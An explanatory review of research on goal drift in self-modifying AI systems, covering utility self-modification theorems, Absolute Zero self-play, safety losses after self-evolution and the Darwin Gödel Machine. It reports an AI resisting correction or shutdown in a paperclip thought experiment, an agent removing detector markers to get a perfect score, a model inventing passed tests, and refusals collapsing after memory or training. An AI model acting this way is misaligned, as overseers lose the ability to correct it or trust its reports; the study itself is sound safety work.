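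An agent that accepts a small change to its utility function will judge the next proposed change by the altered function. After many such changes, the goal could be far from the original, even though every version chose sensibly by its own utility function. A perfect planner would foresee where the series was heading and allow for it, but a limited one might not. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification will do to it, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step. A program that edits a large codebase or retrains a neural network rarely knows what effect the modification will have.

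### Novelty as a utility function

At first sight these theorems have nothing to do with systems that lack a fixed objective. But the proofs never ask what the utility function rewards. Everitt and colleagues list knowledge-seeking agents, an idea of Laurent Orseau's, among those that fit their framework. Such an agent's utility is

u = 1 − ρ(history),

where ρ is the probability that the agent's initial beliefs gave to what has happened so far. A history to which it gave a probability of 0.9 is worth 0.1, and one to which it gave 0.01 is worth 0.99.

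What counts as surprising changes with every observation, just as what counts as new changes with the archive in novelty search. But the utility function can stay constant, because its input is the entire history. Theorem 16 therefore covers a realistic agent with a constant drive for novelty or knowledge, and such an agent will not willingly give up that drive.

The subjects the agent pursues along the way have no such protection. Suppose it earns 0.8 for its first step on any new subject, and half as much for each further step on the same subject. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying with one subject for ever is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.5. Moving to a new subject at every step is worth 8, as long as new subjects don't run out. The agent would reject a rewrite that made it value crystals for ever, for the same reason that the realistic chess program rejected "everything is worth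 1".

A curious agent that attends to people because they are surprising will lose interest as they become predictable. A designer who wants the agent to keep caring about people could try to make the interest permanent, but the agent has a reason to resist that change.

Hibbard reports an argument by Mark Ring and Orseau that knowledge-seeking agents, unlike reward-seeking agents, will not consistently choose to fake their own observations, because an agent learns nothing from observations it has written for itself.

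None of this applies to novelty search as Lehman and Stanley ran it, because the robots had no preference for novelty to protect and the program that selected them did not plan.

### Agents with no utility function to consult

A realistic agent has to look up its current utility function and apply it to a predicted future. The self-copying programs in Tierra did neither, and nor did Ackley and Littman's organisms, which inherited something like a utility function but could not consider changing it. Theorem 16 therefore does not apply to the programs or the organisms, and the goals of both changed.

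Every agent can be described as maximising some utility function, but this does not help predict drift. Everitt and colleagues note that, when self-modification is impossible, any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives the highest score whenever the agent follows that policy. An agent that wanders from one goal to another also maximises such a function, one that rewards wandering in exactly that way. An observer can get a real prediction from the theorem only by knowing that the agent compares possible futures by a standard that somebody could have written down beforehand.

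Omohundro believes that agents without consistent preferences will come under pressure to acquire them. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle without ending up better off. Competitors can profit from such a traveller, so markets and natural selection tend to remove the inconsistencies that somebody is currently exploiting. He expects a self-improving system to go further and search its own design for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

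If he is right, the theorem will come to apply to agents that it doesn't cover at first, but the goals they end up with may depend on accident. The traveller can remove the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Reversing the first makes New York the favourite, the second Chicago, and the third Memphis, and all three outcomes are equally consistent. An agent could therefore undergo its largest change of goals while becoming coherent, and then protect its new goals.

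### What a protected goal costs

Everitt and colleagues name three problems with realistic agents. The first is that they resist correction. Suppose the owners of the chess program realise that it should let beginners win now and then. Its current utility function scores this correction only as a rewrite that will lose games, without distinguishing repair from sabotage, so the program has the same reason to refuse it as to refuse "everything is worth 1". Such an agent would also refuse the kind of departure from its original incentive that Ecoffet and colleagues value in human history.

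Some designers want an agent to start with a rough idea of what people want and refine it through experience. If each refinement replaces the utility function, a realistic agent will prefer to stop refining, because its future self would otherwise pursue something it doesn't value now. A designer can avoid this by keeping the function constant and making it depend on evidence. For example, an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false need not change its utility function when somebody finds a proof. Hibbard describes a similar proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the agent holds a pool of possible utility functions and changes their weights based on what it observes.

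The third problem, exploration, is the most relevant to open-ended systems. Designers often make an agent try random actions so that it does not get stuck with a wrong model of the world. If one step in ten is random and earns 0.1, while each planned step earns 0.6, the average reward falls from 0.6 to 0.55. A realistic agent that sees no benefit in the random steps will remove them. It will keep any experiment whose expected benefit outweighs the lost reward, as Schmidhuber also says of the Gödel machine. But it will lose the exploration whose value it cannot foresee, and open-ended search depends heavily on that exploration.

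### When others reward a change of goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) examine Omohundro's third exception in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an agent may serve its old goal better by visibly adopting a new one. Usually, the agent must expect to gain as measured by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and the others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function.

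In the story that opens their paper, an AI system wants only to make paperclips and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. A promise to look after them would not be believable, since the system would have no reason to keep it once it was safe. It therefore rewrites itself to care about the programmers as much as about paperclips. In an invented example, the system would make 6 units of paperclips if left running, but has an 80 per cent chance of being switched off first, so it can expect to make 1.2 units. If the rewrite halves its output to 3 units but persuades the programmers to leave it on, the rewrite is the better choice even under the old goal.

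This does not contradict Theorem 16, because it breaks one of the assumptions. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's observations do not depend on how it has modified itself, and Hibbard assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program. Programmers who inspect the code and then decide whether to switch the agent off violate both assumptions. So do customers, rivals and regulators who can see enough of an agent's goals to react to them.

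The system then protects the new goal as it had protected the old one. Later in the story, it worries that its earlier self may have hidden a switch that would restore the old goal, and uses a lot of computation to look for it. Nothing makes the system return to paperclips. Each change is the agent's own choice, so a single bargain is not goal drift in the strict sense. But a long series of bargains could produce a goal that neither the designer nor any version of the agent had set out to reach.

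Miller and colleagues expect an agent with no serious rivals to keep its goal. Among many evenly matched agents that are barely surviving, they expect nearly all of the original goal to disappear and the survivors to end up with almost the same utility function. They support this with game theory and a story, not an experiment. The observability condition is also hard to meet, because an agent that can rewrite itself once can do so again, so a cautious partner would want evidence that the new goal will last.

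### Whether a changing learner can still be corrected

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses learning theory to examine whether agents that modify themselves can still learn general rules from a limited number of examples. The agents make any edit they can prove will immediately raise their utility. Unlike a Gödel machine, they don't weigh an edit against better ones they might find later.

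Wang and colleagues prove that the standard guarantee of learning survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined capacity of all the versions that the agent could reach. Capacity is the variety of patterns that a learner can fit. In one of their examples, a learner sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree 19, it can fit any labels on 20 different numbers, so success on those 20 examples is no evidence that it has found a rule that holds elsewhere. If each increase in degree improves the fit, the agent will keep raising the degree. Wang and colleagues propose that the agent accept an edit only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

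*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) defines a self-modifying agent as teachable if it can still absorb human correction after any series of edits that its controls permit. An agent whose capacity far exceeds the number of corrections its supervisors provide could treat each correction as a special case, complying in that instance and changing nothing else. It could also edit its own learning rule. If every edit halved the weight it gave to human feedback, then after ten edits the same correction would move it about a thousandth as far, while the agent kept improving at its task.

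A realistic agent resists correction because correction would lower its present utility. An agent that has stopped being teachable can no longer respond to correction, but may have no motive to resist it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two problems are connected, because if feedback lowers an agent's utility, the agent has a reason to make itself less sensitive to feedback. In either case, human correction no longer keeps the agent's goals from drifting, and its ordinary behaviour may not reveal this.

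The evidence for the safety argument is still limited, consisting mainly of the theory, a small synthetic study in which competence stayed nearly constant while corrections lost their effect, and an analogy with neural networks that gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks. The capacity theorem also assumes examples drawn independently from a fixed source, whereas an open-ended system keeps changing what it learns from. The two-gate rule would at least let such a system grow, because the cap can rise as data accumulates. But if the relevant data is human corrections, the cap can rise only as fast as people supply them.

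## Models that train on tasks they set themselves: Absolute Zero

Wang and colleagues' capacity theorem assumes that a learner's examples come from a fixed source. Some systems instead write their own exercises, so their training data changes as they learn. If goal drift arises at all, Pope expects it to arise in these systems. Language models have trained in roughly this way since at least 2025, and researchers have tested the safety of some of them before and after this training.

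### Choosing what to practise

The 2020 survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* calls agents that generate their own goals and learning signals "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". For example, a robot in a room full of blocks, with no reward from outside, might pick a goal such as stacking two blocks, attempt it, and score itself with a function that measures how close it came. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) explain that choosing goals lets such an agent build its own curriculum, from easy goals to harder ones, until it has mastered every skill within its reach.

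The usual rule is to prefer goals on which the agent is making progress. Suppose the robot compares its last 20 attempts at each goal with the 20 before. It pushed a block successfully 19 times in both sets, and never balanced one on its corner. Its successes at stacking rose from 8 to 12, so it practises stacking until the improvement stops. Some versions of the rule also count a fall in success, so the agent returns to skills it is losing.

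An autotelic agent should change its goals, so a new goal each week is not drift. The rule for choosing goals stays fixed, like the utility function of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents. But the rule depends only on success rates, so it favours throwing blocks through the window if the robot is getting steadily better at that.

### One model in two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built a language model that sets its own coding problems. The same model acts as proposer and solver. Each problem involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples and a short description. Training repeats four steps:

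1. The model reads a few problems from an archive of its earlier ones and writes a new problem that differs from them.
2. A Python interpreter runs the program. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain forbidden packages, or give different outputs when run twice.
3. The model tries to solve the problem, and the interpreter checks its answers.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded problems and answers more likely.

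The archive began with one program that returns its input. Training used no human-written problems, although the underlying model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

A correct answer earns the solver 1. A wrong answer in the right format costs 0.5, and a badly formatted one costs 1. For a valid problem, the proposer's reward depends on the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, r:

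reward for proposing = 1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.875. The reward falls to 0.5 for four successes and 0.125 for seven, and it is zero if the solver always or never succeeds. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to problems that the solver nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring problems of moderate difficulty.

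Both formulas stay fixed, but the same problem loses value as the solver improves, much as a familiar behaviour loses value in novelty search. The proposer then has to find harder problems. During training, its programs became more complex and more varied, although the reward has no term for either quality.

Absolute Zero training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics benchmarks. This was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. Its mathematics average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Learning to propose tasks contributed little to the gains. In a test on another 7-billion-parameter model, leaving the proposer untrained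 lowered the final average only from 46.8 to 45.4.

### What the checker holds in place

The interpreter checks the model's answers, so the model loses reward if it drifts towards wrong ones, whatever problems it has set itself. Nothing in the training loop measures whether the model is honest or would help with a crime. The only safety rule is a ban on certain packages, which protects the computer that runs the programs.

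The score therefore does not record a disposition to refuse harmful requests, much as it did not record the robots' care with the vase in the novelty-search example. The disposition may even be in a weaker position than that care, because this training never rewards refusal. If the model declined to answer one of its own puzzles, it would lose reward as it would for any other failed answer.

At step 132 of training, while planning a new puzzle, a version trained from Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". This worried Zhao and colleagues, who call it the "uh-oh moment". It is less alarming in context, because the proposer's instructions ask for a problem that demands deep reasoning and describe it as an I.Q. test. The model was stating its assignment in grandiose terms. Zhao and colleagues mention several worrying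 passages but don't report how often they occurred or compare them with the model's output before training. The passages are a reason to look further, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but they are very weak evidence of a new goal.

### Safety before and after self-training

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) define misevolution as self-evolution that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful outcomes. This is broader than goal drift, since it also covers an agent that writes insecure software by mistake. They compared each of four published Absolute Zero models with the model it had started from.

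Three of their benchmarks measure the percentage of harmful requests that get a safe response. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, measures how often a model refuses to write malicious software.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
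| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All 14 scores fell. Some of the drops are small. The first model's 4.5-point drop on HarmBench amounts to 18 answers out of 400. But SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests, so chance cannot explain a 6-point drop there. The most striking result is for malicious software, where the smaller coding model went from refusing about 50 of 160 requests to refusing one.

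Shao and colleagues ran the self-training themselves for 200 steps on the two 7-billion-parameter models and measured safety on HarmBench every 10 steps. They report a clear downward trend and conclude that the damage is cumulative. With only one run of each model, we can't tell how much the path would vary with a different random seed. The four published models all moved in the same direction, which suggests that the drift is directional rather than random, but they share a model family and a training method, so they are not four independent confirmations.

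The researchers also tested SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer through its screen. A separate curriculum generator gives it increasingly difficult tasks suited to its current abilities. Before training, the agent refused some harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. After training, when a user asked it to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media, it opened an image editor and began. Across 140 test cases, the rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. On phishing websites the rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent, though there were only a handful of these cases.

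Some of that increase may come from greater skill. SEAgent's success on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0 to 40.5 per cent over the same training, and an agent that can finish more tasks can finish more harmful ones. But skill does not explain the lost refusals. Another language model separately judged whether the agent intended the unsafe action, and this measure also worsened in most categories.

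### Forgetting or a new goal

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may have acquired a goal that harmful answers serve, or it may have lost the habit of refusing, which its training never exercised. The scores alone are not enough to tell which happened. Forgetting requires fewer assumptions, and none of these tests found a model seeking out harm unprompted.

The choice of starting models also makes the results harder to interpret. All four Absolute Zero models were trained from base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little of the later training that teaches an assistant to decline harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B already gave unsafe responses to 36 per cent of HarmBench's requests, so it had no reliable tendency to refuse that further training could weaken. A base model's answer may also be scored as safe because it is too confused to be useful. In one case, however,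 Shao and colleagues found that a model with assistant training, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also became less safe after further training on planning tasks that language models had generated.

For their most informative control, they collected the problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Coder had set itself and solved correctly, and found nothing harmful in them. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of the model to imitate those solutions.

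| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | HarmBench safe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 70.5% |
| Self-play with rewards | 63.5% |
| Imitation of the same self-made solutions | 52.25% |

Imitation did more than twice as much damage as self-play. Shao and colleagues link this to earlier work by Xiangyu Qi and others, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They suspect that pressure to optimise for a task is the main cause.

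This control makes it hard to attribute the loss to the self-play loop, but both copies learned from self-made problems. A further control would apply the same reinforcement learning to problems written by people. Zhao and colleagues compared their system with several models of roughly that kind, some trained from the same Qwen models, so somebody could run the safety tests on those. If those models lost as much, self-set tasks would add to the risk only by letting a system train for much longer without anyone supplying data.

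### The same loss without any retraining

A model can also refuse less often without any change to its parameters. Shao and colleagues also tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B and unrelated to SEAgent. It worked through 50 software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then put those notes into its prompt and asked it for malicious software. Refusals fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

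The model refused almost everything at the start, so weak initial safety does not explain the fall in refusals. Another flaw in the comparison is that the prompt also changed. Before the notes, it described the model only as a helpful coding assistant. Afterwards, it also encouraged the model to learn from earlier successes and use their strategies, which may account for part of the fall. Prompts can matter this much. In two other experiments, the same Qwen2.5-72B model began with refusal rates of 46.3 and 36.3 per cent on the same benchmark, apparently because the set-ups differed.

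Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, supplied the missing control. They gave seven models memories of harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then tested them on harmful requests. In all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, the models carried out more harmful requests with the memories than without. For five of the models, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. Some of the results on a benchmark of harmful browser tasks were:

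| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no memory | With memories | With filler of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

The content of the memories was therefore responsible, not the length of the prompt. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues argue that records of completed tasks contain many ways to proceed but nothing about when to stop. Most of the cases they examined that had turned from safe to unsafe fitted this account. In a minority, the memory had only helped the model format its commands properly, so it could carry out a request it had previously bungled. This minority made up 39 per cent of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated household.

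Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too. An agent that began by refusing too much might therefore improve by refusing less, but in these tests the fall was in refusals of harmful requests.

*SEABench* (2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that improve without changing their parameters. The evolved agents completed 47.2 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 35.7 per cent for unevolved ones. In a larger set of 3,435 attempts each, the evolved agents had 1,105 safety failures and the unevolved ones had 833. The researchers searched for sequences of experience that would cause trouble, and caution that what they found may not be typical.

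*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) proposes a more exact test of how unsafe behaviour carries over from one task to another. An agent first gets a task that gives an unsafe procedure a harmless label, such as "monitoring". It later gets a harmless task with the same label. If it stored the unsafe procedure as a skill cued by that label, it will behave unsafely in the second task, although nobody asked it to.

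These 2026 studies support the memory result, including across models from different companies. They don't replicate the Absolute Zero result, because they didn't change the models' parameters.

### Sudden changes, and changes outside the model

Memory can change behaviour abruptly. Shao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B act as a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, storing the rating it received each time, and gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed. According to the logs, the model had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. Extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would not have predicted the collapse, which is also a problem for any drift index that assumes gradual change.

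A change to the procedure around a model can have a similar effect. In one test, an automatic search improved a coding agent's workflow by having the model write three answers and then combine or choose among them. The agent's refusal rate on requests for malicious software fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. Most of this drop may come simply from giving the model three attempts. If it refused 36.3 per cent of the time independently on each attempt, and the final step always passed over refusals when another answer was available, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts were refusals, which would happen 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of the time. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows how a system can almost stop refusing even though the model is as likely to refuse on each attempt as before.

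The study's tests of tools have less to do with goals. Agents that wrote and reused their own tools behaved insecurely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average. When Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked models to package them, the best model refused in only 7.28 per cent of cases. When asked to check for safety first, the same model refused in 69.0 per cent. These agents mostly failed to detect a danger, and there is no sign that their goals had changed.

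### How much a simple remedy restores

The same researchers tried simple fixes for three of the changes. They gave the retrained model brief safety training on 1,000 pairs of examples. They told the agent with memories to treat those memories as references and make its own decision, and they added a line about safety to the final step of the workflow.

| What had changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
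|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (Absolute Zero, 7B base) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

No remedy restored the original level. The first came closest, but its gain was only 13 answers out of 400, and people had to supply the safety data from outside the loop. The memory remedy recovered about a quarter of what the agent had lost without reducing its ordinary performance, and the agent still solved 60 per cent of the software problems.

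Deleting an agent's memory is a more complete repair, because the parameters have not changed and the original model comes back. Deletion is also a stronger test for drift than reminding an agent of its instructions. By this standard, the model kept its disposition to refuse, and the notes in its memory overrode it. The harm is the same for anyone who uses the agent with its memory switched on. A memory can also pass to other agents that never had the experience.

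Self-training can't be undone as easily, except by going back to an older copy. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests a mechanism that could apply to both: a system that keeps updates because they are useful, without considering safety, can keep updates that are safe only in the situations where it tried them. The survey does not claim to have shown this.

### When a means becomes an end

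The loss of refusals shows that a constraint has weakened. Intrinsification, in which an agent comes to pursue something for its own sake because it so often accompanied success, would change the agent's goals more directly. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2023 that this might happen to AI agents. It is plausible because reward strengthens whatever an agent did before it succeeded, without distinguishing the actions that were only means to that success.

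The refund-giving agent looks like an example, and Shao and colleagues describe a related case as clear evidence of goal drift. They gave an agent a memory they had written, in which refunds had usually earned high satisfaction scores. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent gave a refund. Across 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, several leading models followed the record of past success against someone's real interests more than 60 per cent of the time, while none did so without the memory.

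But the prompt for the service cases defined success as a satisfaction score of 90 or more. The agent was pursuing that goal by giving refunds, a method its records supported. The score was a poor proxy for what the business wanted, so the objective was badly chosen, like the vacuum cleaner's. To show intrinsification, the agent would have to keep giving refunds after learning that they no longer raised its score, and preferably give up something else to do so. The experiment did not test whether it would.

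In Absolute Zero, the proposer earns more when its puzzles are hard, so the model might acquire a general preference for convoluted code. Zhao and colleagues compared programs the model wrote as proposer with programs it wrote as solver to do the same job. The proposer's programs were slightly more complex on average, and the solver's tended to be more efficient. The difference is small, but it suggests that convoluted code did not spread from the proposer role to the solver role.

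The evaluation by Arike and colleagues comes closest to a real test, but the model's parameters stay fixed, so an agent that fails to return to its original goal may only be continuing a pattern in the preceding text. None of these experiments has shown a language model pursuing for its own sake something it once pursued only as a means. An experimenter could test for this by training a model with rewards on tasks where one resource always leads to success, then giving it new tasks, with an empty memory, where the resource is useless and collecting it requires giving something up. If the model understood this and still collected the resource, it would have acquired a new goal.

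## Coding agents that rewrite their own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Absolute Zero adjusts a model's parameters. Other systems leave the parameters alone and improve the program around the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to a scaffold are usually faster to make and easier to reverse than changes to a model, and people can read them because they are text and code.

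In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO stored its problem-solving rules as code that it could edit and test. Ren and colleagues report that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed rules that had drifted in unproductive directions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent of the same name that edits its own code. Automatic coding tests take over the role that the user had in EURISKO, and they also replace the proofs used by the original Gödel machine.

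### How the agents reproduce

The system starts with an archive that contains one coding agent. The agent is a frozen language model, meaning one whose parameters never change, plus a short program that gives it two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files. Each iteration then produces a new agent:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive in a weighted lottery.
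2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On the main benchmark, an agent that solves over 40 per cent of these and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
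5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

According to the paper's appendix, o1 analyses the parent agent's logs because it reasoned better than the other models available at the time, although the main text describes the parent as analysing them itself.

The last step applies a minimal criterion, so a child can score worse than its parent and still join the archive and have offspring. This happened at iterations 4 and 56 in the lineage of the best agent on the main benchmark.

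The lottery favours agents that score well and have few children. If α is the share of tasks an agent has solved and n is the number of its children that can edit code, its weight is

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent's chance of being selected as a parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. A childless agent that solves half its tasks has a weight of 0.5, while one that solves a fifth has a weight of 0.047 and is about a tenth as likely to be selected. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two have almost equal chances. Only agents with perfect scores are excluded from selection.

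### Results, and what became of the benchmark

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and for another 80 on Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one part removed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
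| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

These scores come from subsets of the benchmarks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing a single passage. They also learned to attempt a task several times and have a language model choose the best attempt.

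The comparison suggests that both the archive and the self-editing helped, but the full run on SWE-bench Verified cost about $22,000, while the first two reduced versions cost about $10,000 each. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gain there was at least repeatable.

The evidence that the improvements carry over to other models is less clear than the paper suggests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, the best agent from SWE-bench Verified scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent. But the best agent from Polyglot, which had evolved with o3-mini, scored only about one percentage point higher than the original when either of two Claude models replaced o3-mini. Some of its changes may have compensated for weaknesses particular to o3-mini.

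The scores are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since found flaws in SWE-bench Verified. A benchmark can stay fixed for a whole run and still be a poor measure of ability. OpenAI released this one in 2024 as a set of tasks that people had checked and found solvable. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and said the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability.

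### What the agents can change

| Part | Can the agents edit it? | What it influences |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's parameters | No | Skills and dispositions from training |
| Coding tasks and their tests | No | What counts as success |
| Rule for choosing parents | No | How much success affects reproduction |
| Rule for keeping children | No | Whether agents can still edit code |
| o1 and its instructions | No | The direction of each proposed change |
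| Agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Yes | How the agent uses its model |

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore has a fixed objective in the sense used here, although its search is open-ended in other respects. Its explicit incentive cannot drift unless an agent breaks out of these limits. In every iteration, o1 is also instructed to propose something that would improve the agent's general coding ability. This helps keep the goal stable, because even a parent agent with strange prompts of its own gets its next task from o1.

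Selection is less likely to preserve dispositions that the coding tests do not measure. Suppose an edit makes an agent less careful about deleting files and lowers its score by one percentage point. If the agent previously solved half its tasks, its weight in the random selection of parents falls by about 5 per cent. Chance alone can move a score on 60 tasks by as much as six points, so the loss would have little effect on selection. The agents' carefulness could then change by something close to neutral drift, or carelessness could spread if it saved time.

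Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment, and that agents may become too complicated for people to understand. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored their performance and code changes, and recorded every agent's ancestry. They found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour, and most edits concerned coding ability.

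This is reassuring about what the agents did on coding tasks, but weak evidence about how they would respond to a harmful request. The agents discovered a workflow of making several attempts and choosing among them. In tests by Shao and colleagues, a similar workflow made another coding agent refuse far less often. An engineer reading the code would see a sensible way to catch mistakes, and would have to test the agent before and after the edit to learn its effect on refusals.

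### An agent that disabled its own detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call instead of making a real one. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed and gave their running time, although it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program insert markers in the log whenever it actually used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three coding tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations. If there were none, it could earn a second point if the model used tools every time the agent called the model. The final score was the average across the tasks, with a maximum of 2. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and instructed them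 not to change the markers.

Two agents stood out over 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67 by making real progress. Its ancestors improved the records of tool use, then tried remedies such as deleting invented tool calls from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line, but it did so by removing the markers that the detector looked for in the log. The model could still invent tool calls without being detected.

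Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. The evidence doesn't establish that the agent worked out how to cheat. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, and the agent could not read the detector. It may have disabled the detector by accident while tidying up the log, and the scoring rule then rewarded the result. The organisms in Avida also evolved past Ofria's test without any intention to deceive. But the researchers found that hacking was more common when agents could see the checking code, so knowledge of the test probably guides some edits.

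Either way, this is exploitation of a fixed score, not goal drift. The formula rewarded the absence of markers in every iteration, and the language model's parameters never changed. As with the robot vacuum cleaner, the researchers' measure had differed from their goal from the start.

Exploitation can still lead to drift. If agent 114 had children, they would inherit a log without markers and score well on the first part of the test however often their model invented tool calls. Selection within that family would no longer act on this fault, which could become more or less common by chance. The scoring formula would be unchanged, but it would no longer prevent drift because an agent controlled the evidence used to calculate the score.

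To check whether agent 114 had also acquired a tendency to evade tests, an experimenter could restore the markers in several copies, give each copy unrelated improvements to make, and count how often the copies removed the markers again. If they did so no more often than copies of the original agent, the exploit was probably a single edit rather than evidence of a new tendency.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

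In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed procedure decides what each parent should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. A hyperagent is one program that combines a task agent, which solves problems, with a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent gets the location of the code, the results of earlier evaluations and the number of iterations left. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

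The instructions to o1 restated the aim in every iteration, but a hyperagent's instructions about what to improve are part of the code it can rewrite. If a meta agent began to pursue a different aim, only the evaluation of its children would counteract the change.

The change made the system useful beyond programming. One task was to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, and another was to write reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. After 100 iterations, the median results on test tasks over five runs were as follows:

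| Version | Predicting paper decisions | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full hyperagent system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unadapted | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

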